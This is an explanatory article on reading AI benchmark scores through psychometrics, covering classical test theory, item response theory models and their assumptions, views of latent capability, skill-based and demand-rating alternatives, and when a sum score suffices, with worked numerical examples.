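# Capability as a latent variable in AI benchmarks: what scores assume, how misfitting questions are found, and how to count them

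## What does it mean to read a benchmark score as a capability?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to many AI models and mark by the same rules. Developers, researchers and regulators use the results to compare models, track progress and decide whether a system is fit for a particular use. Most benchmarks give each model one headline score, usually the percentage of questions it answered correctly. For over a century, psychometrics, the science of measuring people by tests, has studied what such scores mean, and much of the vocabulary for analysing benchmarks comes from it.

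Suppose a model answers 400 of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark correctly. Its developer reports 80%, and readers conclude that the model is good at mathematics. They are using results on 500 particular problems to infer a broader ability, which would also show in problems that nobody has posed yet.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, distinguishes two generalizations inside this conclusion. The first is from the 500 problems to other problems of the same kind, which ordinary statistics handles well. If the problems are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the model's success rate on the whole pool probably lies between 76% and 84%. The second is from the pool to mathematical ability itself, and therefore to problems in other wordings and formats and to the work for which someone wants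 the model. Adding problems from the pool narrows the 76–84% range but doesn't support this wider claim. The chapter gives the example of an imagined coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site. Its rankings barely change between runs, but the scores measure memorised solutions, since the top models are exactly those that had the site in their training data.

Psychometricians call the property a test is meant to measure the construct, which here is mathematical ability. To connect the construct with data, they use a latent variable, a quantity that analysts can't observe directly but infer from the pattern of answers, usually by assuming it is a common cause of those answers. The latent variable may not match the construct. For example, analysts could easily fit a latent variable to the scraped coding benchmark, but it would track familiarity with one website.

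### The table behind the score

Each question or task that evaluators score separately is an item. The response matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per item, holding 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A made-up example with four models and five mathematics items:

| | Arithmetic | Linear equation | Probability | Geometry | Olympiad problem | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
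| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum score is the number of items a model answered correctly, and the average score is that number divided by the total number of items. Models A and B both average 80%. Model A missed only the olympiad problem, which C and D also missed. Model B solved that problem but missed the arithmetic problem that every other model got right. The averages don't show this odd pattern, so someone who looks only at them has no reason to investigate it. B may have made a careless mistake, the grading program may have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format, or B may have seen the olympiad problem in training.

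Published scores have the same uncertainty. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that this percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the remaining 14.3% reflects limits of the model, momentary lapses or bad questions.

Real response matrices are less tidy than the example. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* describes the one for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, as 134 rows by 500 columns. Each row is a language model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, so any estimated "ability" belongs partly to the scaffold. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that grows over time, has 72 rows and 1,055 columns and is only 88.8% full because older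 models faced only the earlier problems. Newer models also tend to be stronger, so the missing entries are not random, and a plain average over the problems each model attempted would compare models on different sets of problems.

### Classical test theory

Classical test theory, the older of the two main frameworks for analysing such tables, starts from the total. It splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

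X = T + E

The true score is the average score a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. If a model's answers vary from run to run and it scores 396, 404 and 400 on a 500-problem benchmark, its true score is probably near 400. The errors on the three runs would then be about −4, +4 and 0.

A true score, T, is specific to one test. Adding harder problems to the benchmark lowers T, even though the model has not changed. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) describes it as an important shortcoming that classical models offer no clear way to separate the characteristics of the test taker from those of the items. Zhuang and colleagues imagine a medical AI system that scores 20% on one medical benchmark and 99% on another. Classical test theory gives this system two true scores, and its equation does not relate them.

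The framework remains popular because it requires little of the data. Analysts can describe an item by the share of models that pass it and by its item–rest correlation, the correlation between success on that item and the score on all the others. Both figures are calculated directly from the table and depend on which models are in it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies these statistics to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and to its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The MMLU figures come from 66 models released before November 2023 and the MMLU-Pro figures from 72 released after June 2024. The paper therefore warns against comparing difficulty across the two benchmarks, since an item may look easy only because the models tested on it were stronger.

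### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that work with single answers instead of totals. For each pairing of an AI model with an item, they give the chance of a correct answer as a function of the AI model's ability, written θ (theta), and of properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

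P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The item's difficulty b is on the same scale as ability θ, and the chance of passing depends only on the difference between them. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. An AI model with θ = 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 with probability 0.73 and an item of difficulty 2 with probability 0.27. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by e, about 2.7.

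Under the Rasch model all items share one S-shaped curve, shifted left or right by difficulty. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, lets the steepness vary as well:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter a is the item's discrimination. Take two AI models with abilities 0 and 1 and an item of difficulty 0. With a = 2, their chances of success are 0.50 and 0.88, so the item separates them well. With a = 0.2, their chances are 0.50 and 0.55, so the item barely separates them.

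On a multiple-choice item even a hopeless test taker sometimes picks the right option. The three-parameter model, or 3PL, therefore adds a floor c, which would be about 0.25 for four options and blind guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The four-parameter model, or 4PL, adds a ceiling d below which even the strongest test taker may stay:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

At θ = b the chance of success now lies halfway between floor and ceiling, so b still marks the middle of the curve but no longer the point of even odds. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) gives the usual reading of the two limits in education: the floor stands for guessing and the ceiling for inattention or slips. The formulas nest. Setting d = 1 in the 4PL gives the 3PL, setting c = 0 as well gives the 2PL, and fixing a = 1 for every item brings back the Rasch model. For an AI model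 with θ = 1 the four work out as follows:

| IRT model | Parameter values | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | none besides b | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2PL | a = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3PL | a = 2, c = 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 4PL | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

The guessing floor nearly triples the chance of a correct answer on the hard item but barely changes it on the easy one. Many of a weak model's correct answers on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark may therefore be lucky guesses.

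Whether a floor or ceiling makes sense depends on the task. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) keep the guessing parameter for classification problems but drop it for video games, where an agent that acts at random scores poorly. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) note that the floor can drop below the chance level when one wrong option systematically attracts models. A low ceiling, which can reflect inattention in human test-takers, may in their setting mean that the official answer is wrong, so even the strongest models rarely match it.

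Estimating extra parameters takes more data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared IRT models with one to four parameters per item on several safety benchmarks, using about 170 response patterns. The 4PL was never the best model. On several benchmarks it even fitted worse than the 3PL, which should be impossible because the 3PL is a special case of it; the fitting procedure had failed with up to 5,000 parameters to estimate. Adding the 3PL's floor improved the fit, by a standard criterion, only on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. A lenient automatic judge there plausibly affects some items much as guessing does. Land and Bikel did use the 4PL successfully, with 114 AI models and roughly 21,000 items, but not by estimating everything at once. They first estimated abilities under a more restricted IRT model, from items that agreed with the overall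 ranking, and then held those abilities fixed while they fitted each item separately. They wanted to find wrong answer keys, and the 4PL's ceiling is the informative part of the curve for that purpose. An analyst who only wants to rank models has less reason to estimate it.

### Where the ability number comes from

Nobody observes θ, a or b, so analysts have to estimate them all from the table of ones and zeros. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a classic procedure that goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. Analysts start with provisional abilities, such as the number of correct answers. They treat these as known and estimate the item parameters that make the observed answers most likely. Then they treat the item parameters as known, re-estimate the abilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

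Ranking models by estimated ability can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) stresses that accuracy treats all items equally, whereas an IRT estimate takes their difficulty and discrimination into account. In the 2PL, a correct answer is stronger evidence of ability when the item has higher discrimination, so models A and B in the table above could receive different ability estimates despite equal scores. The Rasch model is the only one of the four IRT models here in which the number of correct answers contains all the table's information about a model's ability.

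The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Analysts therefore set the zero and unit by convention, usually by giving the AI models in the table an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those models, as Zhuang and colleagues explain. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ability estimate does not automatically carry over from one population to another. For it to carry over, the items must, among other things, behave the same way across the groups of respondents.

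The probabilities also need interpretation when the test taker is a computer program. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) points out that an AI model is often deterministic at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from its choice of words. Such a model either always passes a given item or always fails it, so a probability of 0.73 has to describe something else, such as the share of similarly able models that pass. With randomness switched on, evaluators can estimate the probability directly by asking the model the same question a hundred times and taking the share of correct answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* observes that these answers are independent if the model keeps no memory between queries, whereas a person would remember the question.

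### Three assumptions

The step from a table of answers to a single θ per model rests on assumptions that a benchmark can violate.

**Unidimensionality** means that one latent variable accounts for the associations among items. Once analysts know a model's θ and an item's parameters, knowing what kind of item it is should not improve their predictions. A benchmark that mixes mathematics with coding can easily break this assumption. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will do better than another model on some items and worse on others, and the single score then blends two abilities in proportions set by how many items of each kind the benchmark happens to contain.

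The second dimension need not be a meaningful ability. Task 15 of bAbI, an older collection of synthetic reading tests, asks for simple deductions, such as which animal Emily fears, given that Emily is a wolf and wolves fear mice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the task's items by how models performed on them, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models differed partly in how much they favoured particular animals, which has nothing to do with deduction.

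**Local independence** means that answers to different items are unrelated once ability is fixed. For two items the condition reads:

P(both correct | θ) = P(first correct | θ) × P(second correct | θ)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives several questions about one reading passage as the standard example of a violation of independence. Suppose models of a certain ability pass each of two such questions half the time. If the answers were independent, these models would pass both a quarter of the time. But if both answers depend only on whether a model has understood the passage, it will tend to pass both or fail both, and the rate of passing both approaches one half. The second answer then adds little information to the first, so an analyst who treats them as separate evidence will overstate the precision of the score.

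A language model's answers can violate local independence even though the model usually sees each question afresh. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the dependence comes from factors two items share beyond the ability being measured, rather than from memory. A shared passage can therefore be seen as a small additional dimension confined to a few items, so local independence and unidimensionality tend to fail together.

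**Monotonicity** means that more ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call it the key assumption of the approach, whichever IRT model an analyst chooses. The simplest way to break it is with a wrong answer key. If the key for a geometry problem gives 36 degrees when the angle is 37, weak models will occasionally get 36 by mistake, while strong models will work out 37 and be marked wrong. The question's curve then slopes downwards, and a 2PL model that permits negative values of *a* will estimate one.

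For three items from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* sorts 66 models into six equal groups by their score on the remaining items and plots each group's success rate. On one item, with an item–rest correlation of 0.84, success rises with overall performance. On the other two, whose correlations are near zero or negative, some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse than weaker ones. A falling curve is a reason to inspect the item, but it doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, because the item may draw on a skill that the rest of the test neglects.

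### How IRT reached machine learning

Rasch's 1960 book and a 1968 book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick laid the foundations of IRT for educational and psychological testing. The 2PL and 3PL come from Birnbaum's contribution to the 1968 book, and psychometricians had added the fourth parameter by 1981.

Machine-learning researchers took up these tools in the mid-2010s. The earliest applications that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo cite include papers from 2015 and 2016 on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. To apply the tools, researchers only had to treat the dataset as the test, each data point as an item and each classifier as a respondent, as *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) also does. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) brought the method to natural language processing. It followed a procedure close to that of a professional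 test developer, keeping an item in the scale only after checking the number of factors, local independence and the fit of the item's curve.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treated whole video games as items and game-playing agents as respondents. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach from right-or-wrong answers to continuous ones, so that it could assess the probabilities a classifier assigns to its answers. Researchers then began using IRT to study the tests as well as the test takers. As Zhuang and colleagues recount, a 2021 study by Pedro Rodriguez and others estimated item parameters for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and inspected sixty of its items by hand. Some of the items with negative discrimination contained annotation errors. In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used IRT to choose 100 MMLU items from which they could closely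 estimate a language model's score on the full test.

All of this work requires the answers to individual items. Evaluators produce these in every benchmark run but have often discarded them after computing the average. Much more of this data is now public. OpenEval, the archive accompanying *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Stanford AIMS Lab has catalogued 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full response matrices. The largest table that Truong and Koyejo use comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models, and covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format and a shared repository where evaluators can submit results, including individual answers. These collections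 overlap because OpenEval includes results from older repositories, so adding their totals would count some data more than once.

Most of the individual tables also have far more questions than models. In a school examination, thousands of pupils answer a few dozen questions. The MMLU-Pro matrix in the Stanford catalogue has 12,257 questions and 48 models, so an analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from 48 right-or-wrong scores.

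## Why do evaluators assume a capability behind the answers?

Evaluators use IRT because they want to predict results on particular new questions, compare models that answered different questions, test with fewer questions, and explain why models that pass one question tend to pass others. An average does these things badly or not at all. However, an IRT analysis takes far more estimation than averaging and rests on assumptions that the data may violate.

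### Predicting particular questions

The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a benchmark made from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this score gives no informed estimate of the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even if we know whether the problem is very easy or very hard. An ability estimate is more useful because it can be combined with an item's difficulty to predict the chance of a correct answer. If a language model's ability is 1.5, the Rasch model predicts a 92% chance of a correct answer on an item of difficulty −1 and an 18% chance on an item of difficulty 3.

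IRT estimates those difficulties from other models' answers to the same questions. It can therefore fill empty cells in a response matrix, but it has no difficulty estimate for a question that no model has tried. A model's average score on old questions still predicts its average on new questions of the same kind, without any latent variable. To predict whether a model will answer a single untried question correctly, someone has to judge the question's difficulty from its content.

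### Comparing models that answered different questions

Averages also mislead when models are tested on different questions, as in LiveCodeBench, where the older models were tested only on the earlier problems. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example. System A has ability 2.0 and is tested only on hard questions, with an average difficulty of 1.0. System B has ability −0.5 and is tested only on easy questions, with an average difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the average difficulty of its questions, so with a discrimination of 1 both have an expected success rate of 73%, although their abilities are 2.5 units apart.

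Kang ran simulations to see how often this spoils a ranking. He chose true abilities and item parameters, generated successes and failures from the 2PL formula, and left part of the table of results empty. He then ranked the systems twice, first by their average score on the items they were tested on and then by the abilities estimated by a fitted 2PL model. The last two columns below give each ranking's rank correlation with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

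| Simulated setting | Share of system–item pairs tested | Gap between easiest and hardest item | Ranking by average | Ranking by 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Driverless cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the drug trials, hospitals correspond to items. The drug that ranked ninth of ten in true effectiveness was tried only at the three hospitals with the mildest cases, so its average placed it sixth. The best drug was tried at four hospitals with harder cases overall. Only one hospital tried both drugs, so comparing them on shared results alone would have meant discarding most of the data.

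Kang also varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5. When results were missing at random, the average's correlation with the true ranking never fell below 0.77. When whether a result was missing depended on difficulty, the average's correlation fell as low as 0.24, while the 2PL's stayed at 0.993 or above. The 2PL needs some overlap to do this, and in the simulations every system had results on at least two items and every item had results from at least three systems.

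This result is stronger evidence against averages than for the 2PL. Averages go wrong whenever items differ in difficulty and systems face different mixtures of them, whatever formula governs the answers. But the 2PL's near-perfect record comes from data simulated with a 2PL. Kang gave each system a single ability, made the items independent given that ability, and gave every success curve the shape the 2PL assumes. The experiment shows that a fitted 2PL recovers the truth when the data follow a 2PL, but it can't show that real benchmark data do. If real models had separate abilities for mathematics and coding, there might be no single true order to recover. Kang accepts this limit and calls for validation on real results. The simulations also gave each system at least 100 trials on every item it faced, while most benchmarks record one answer per item. A test on real data could hide some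 answers in a complete response matrix and check whether the 2PL predicts them better than averages do.

### Measuring with fewer questions

A question that a model is almost certain to pass provides little information about its ability. Under the Rasch model, a question adds P(1 − P) to the precision of an ability estimate, where P is the model's chance of passing it. That is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 at a 95% chance, so one question at even odds adds about as much precision as five at a 95% chance. For this reason, adaptive tests select each question based on the answers so far. Kang cites a 2026 proposal by Ndzomga to test AI agents only on tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, which cut the cost of evaluation by 44–70%.

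Evaluators can shorten a test by predicting the answers to skipped questions even if the underlying ability doesn't exist. Any method that predicted those answers accurately would save as many questions. But the saving depends on the statistical model's predictions holding for the skipped questions. If some of them have wrong answer keys or draw on a separate skill, evaluators who use only the shortened test may never find out.

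### Explaining why successes go together

A model's success on one question helps to predict its success on others. The usual explanation for these correlations is a common cause. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence tests in 1904, and IRT's assumption of local independence expresses the same idea.

Other mechanisms can also produce correlations. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, in which any two mental tests correlate because they share some basic processes, even though no single process is involved in all the tests. Benchmark questions could correlate in the same way if some pairs require arithmetic, some long-range memory and some a particular answer format. Factor analysis can test whether the correlations among AI benchmarks point to a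 general factor. But claiming that a general capability causes those correlations goes further than using one to predict missing scores, because the claim can be false even when the predictions are good.

### The realist view

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent-variable analysis makes sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the test. For example, suppose an analyst uses item response theory (IRT) to estimate that model A is more able than model B, and calculates the probability that this ranking is wrong. The ranking can be wrong only if A and B have a true order.

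Their second argument is that if "ability" is only a name for a score, then the score on items 1 and 2 is a different quantity from the score on items 2 and 3. It would then make no sense to say that all three items measure the same thing, as unidimensionality requires, or to place two models on one scale after they had answered different items.

Borsboom and colleagues do not infer that an ability exists from the fit of a statistical model. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which Wood treated people's coin tosses as answers to a test. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, because independent tosses are what the model predicts for people who all have the same ability. A good fit therefore leaves open whether the ability exists, and the realist needs other evidence for it.

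The causal claim is also limited to differences between people. Results from many people on one occasion can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues denied that such data show Einstein's intelligence causing his answers, because the analysis treats his intelligence as a constant, and a constant can't covary with anything. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable must act within the individual if it is a cause at all. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom's reply, credits the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. On the 2003 view, an ability estimated from 48 language models describes how the models differ but leaves open how any one of them arrives at an answer.

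AI evaluators are better equipped to close this gap than psychologists are. They can put the same question to one model many times in fresh sessions, and developers can change the model itself. Stanford AIMS Lab calls a test valid when the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. It suggests probing whether the construct produces the answers by changing a model's training data or fine-tuning. Clean interventions are rare, though, because training usually changes several things at once.

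The philosophical positions differ on how to treat items that don't fit. For example, a benchmark of modern programming problems might include one in COBOL, an old business language. The problem's answer key is correct, but success on it is unrelated to success on the rest. A realist who thinks the benchmark measures one programming ability would say that the COBOL item hardly measures that ability. On this view, evaluators can drop the item without changing what the test measures, just as someone can discard a broken thermometer without changing what temperature is.

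### Ability as a useful summary

An evaluator can also treat θ as a number that summarizes many answers and predicts others, without claiming that anything in the model corresponds to it. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism. Borsboom and colleagues object that it can't explain why the predictions work. They also ask why an instrumentalist should weight items according to latent-variable theory rather than in some other way.

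In AI evaluation, analysts can answer the second objection by using whichever weights best predict held-out answers. That is enough for an evaluator who wants to fill gaps in a leaderboard. The first objection matters more when conditions change. A summary that predicted well for last year's models may fail for models trained with a new method, and an instrumentalist has no causal explanation to help predict when this will happen.

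On this view, the COBOL item gets little weight because it doesn't help predict the other answers. It neither belongs to the ability nor falls outside it. The evaluator needs a separate score to predict COBOL work.

### The score as an index

The discussion so far has assumed that an ability produces the answers, which psychometricians call reflective measurement. In formative measurement, the items together make up the score. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which a researcher may compute from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

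*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) considers treating IQ as an index of this kind, comparable to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices without causing them. Suitable items in a reflective test are exchangeable, and adding more measures the same variable more precisely, whereas replacing an item in a formative test generally changes what the score means. No set of weights is right for every purpose, so people choose weights on practical grounds, such as how well the index predicts success at school or work. An intelligence index could even include the number of books a person owns if that improved the prediction.

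Many benchmarks look formative on this account. A bank might assemble an index from the tasks its programmers do and weight each by how often it comes up. If the bank still runs COBOL systems, the COBOL item is essential, and its lack of correlation with the other items is a reason to keep it, because it adds information they don't supply. Removing it to make the test more consistent would make the index worse. One drawback of this view is that an index doesn't explain why its items correlate. Another is that a model that has answered only some of the items has no score unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about the missing answers.

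### Skills that support one another

Network models explain correlations without a common cause. In the mutualism model that van der Maas and colleagues describe, cognitive skills help one another to grow, as when a child's vocabulary supports reasoning and reasoning supports vocabulary. Each skill i has its own limit Kᵢ, set by genes and environment, and gains something from every skill linked to it. For two skills x₁ and x₂ that help each other with strength M, growth stops when

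x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

Suppose the two limits vary equally and independently from person to person. If the link between the skills has strength M = 0.2, the finished skills still have a correlation of 0.38, because a high limit on either skill raises both. With many skills and equal links, the mutualism model implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Critics have objected that the general factor is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should make correlations grow through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reject the premise of that objection. Van der Maas and colleagues also complain that a century of research on the general factor has not produced agreement on what it is.

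The overlap between the two kinds of model goes further. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, took a network from the physics of magnetism in which every element influences every other equally. With answers coded +1 and −1, the probability of a whole pattern depends on each item's easiness and on the square of the summed answers. A standard identity replaces the exponential of any square:

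exp(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2sθ − θ²) dθ

The identity introduces a variable θ, and the answers are independent once θ is fixed. With a suitable distribution of ability, the network is equivalent to the Rasch model. Kruis and Maris prove a third equivalence, in which selection produces the correlations. If an archive kept mainly models that passed nearly everything or failed nearly everything, unrelated items would correlate within it. Networks with unequal links correspond in the same way to IRT models with several abilities.

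Response data alone therefore can't distinguish among a common cause, mutual support and selection, but experiments could. If developers trained a model narrowly on one skill and left any common cause untouched, the linked skills should improve under mutual support but not under a pure common-cause account. In a network, the COBOL item would be an isolated point, which suggests that its skill neither helps nor benefits from the others on the test. It may also mean that the test lacks the connecting skill. Kruis and Maris similarly suggest that, in a network reading, an item that behaves differently across groups may signal a missing node.

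### Does every evaluation presuppose a theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators can't avoid these choices by reporting a plain average. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what being capable means and which differences between answers are noise. An average and an IRT ability estimate rest on different assumptions.

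Both of those options give one number per model. Jo and Wilson describe alternatives from educational testing that represent a model by its skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a test taker either has or has not mastered each skill, and a table made in advance lists the skills each item requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test taker who has mastered both answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and anyone else answers correctly with the guessing probability g. If s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the chances are 90% and 20%. In another version, for problems that can be solved in more than one way, any one of the listed skills is enough. A Bayesian network of skills adds links between skills, so evidence about one changes the estimate of another. In either framework, the COBOL item may simply require a skill that no other item requires.

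To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson analysed seven open language models on eight tasks in four ways. Average accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models alike. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a sarcasm task and a word-category task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because its questions were easier. The two skill-based analyses disagreed about social reasoning. The language models did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social-reasoning scores. The Bayesian network also included a skill for world knowledge, which accounted for much of the poor performance, so its social-reasoning scores were markedly higher. Jo and Wilson drew up the skill lists themselves as a demonstration, so the disagreement shows how much a diagnosis can depend on the theory behind it but does not establish which diagnosis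 is right.

They also doubt that theories made for people carry over unchanged. Those theories treat errors as random and unrelated to ability. An AI model's errors shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. Adapted to this, the equation of classical test theory becomes

score on an item = true performance + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

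A benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, and the same people or pipeline often wrote all the questions. If a model handles their style badly, it loses points across the test, and adding more questions in the same style won't fix that. Evaluators usually try to fix this by asking each question in several wordings. This helps only if the effects of the chosen wordings average out to zero across the range of natural wordings, which nobody can fully verify.

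Response times are also hard to interpret when methods from human testing are applied to AI. In people they reflect effort and deliberation, but for an AI service they may reflect server load. For models that vary the length of their reasoning, the number of reasoning steps or the computing power used on an item may be a closer equivalent.

Jo and Wilson consider the reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful as long as they help developers improve their systems. They accept that use but maintain that it still involves assumptions about which variation matters. The dispute matters less when a developer uses a fixed test only to choose between two versions of one model, and more when an announcement presents the same score as a measure of reasoning.

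### Rating the demands of each question in advance

Zhou and colleagues specify the abilities before looking at any results. Their preprint dates from 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the publication list of Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* programme. They wrote 18 rubrics for grading what a question demands, mostly in cognitive abilities and fields of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. In a classic psychology puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings.

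The next step is to test a model on the rated questions and plot its success against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version. Suppose a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. The ability scores don't depend on other models' answers, so they don't shift when the comparison group changes, whereas IRT estimates can. The ratings also estimate a new question's demands before anyone has answered it, which IRT doesn't do.

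*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) states that IRT derives an item's difficulty from its success curve, whereas the rubrics define it by the content of the task. The paper then translates difficulty into an estimated success rate for the whole world population. To shorten tests, *Scales++* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of these dimensions to choose smaller sets of questions.

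Microsoft reports that the method predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure needs a comparison, because always predicting success for a model that passes 80% of questions is already 80% accurate. In the preprint, predictions based on the demand ratings did better than those based on text embeddings or fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The ratings also show when a benchmark measures more than one thing, such as a test of logical reasoning that may depend heavily on specialist knowledge. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

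The rubrics are themselves based on a theory of capability, a taxonomy that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. The demands that people recognise in a question may not be the ones that make it hard for a language model. Zhou and colleagues partly account for this by using separate scales for how unusual a question is and for its volume. Ten easy additions marked as one item, for example, are harder than one addition but don't require more mathematical skill. When a strong model fails an item whose ratings are all well below its abilities, the ratings narrow the possible explanations. The answer key may be wrong, the model may have slipped, or the question may make a demand that no rubric covers.

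## What does an average score assume about the questions?

An average records how many questions a model answered correctly but not which ones. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a sum score is a measurement model with strong assumptions, most obviously that every question contributes equally to the estimate of ability.

An average score keeps all the information that an AI model's answers give about its ability only if the Rasch model holds, meaning that questions differ only in difficulty. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often the AI model will succeed on tasks of a certain kind can use the average without that assumption, but this estimate supports fewer conclusions.

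### When the total is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and gets 62 heads. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because also knowing which tosses came up heads wouldn't improve the estimate.

For a benchmark, the unknown quantity is a model's ability θ. The sum score is sufficient if, among models with the same sum score, the pattern of right and wrong answers is unrelated to ability:

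P(pattern | sum score, θ) = P(pattern | sum score)

Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) write in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that one can ignore which items a person passed or failed.

The Rasch model has this property. For example, some models may pass exactly one of two items, an easy one of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 2.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing only the easy item | Chance of passing only the hard item | Ratio |
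|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 7.4 |

At every ability, 88% of the models with one correct answer passed the easy item. Passing only the hard item is unusual, but equally unusual for stronger and weaker models with the same total. Success on the hard item is evidence of high ability and failure on the easy item is evidence of low ability, and under the Rasch model the two cancel exactly.

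### From a sufficient total to the Rasch model

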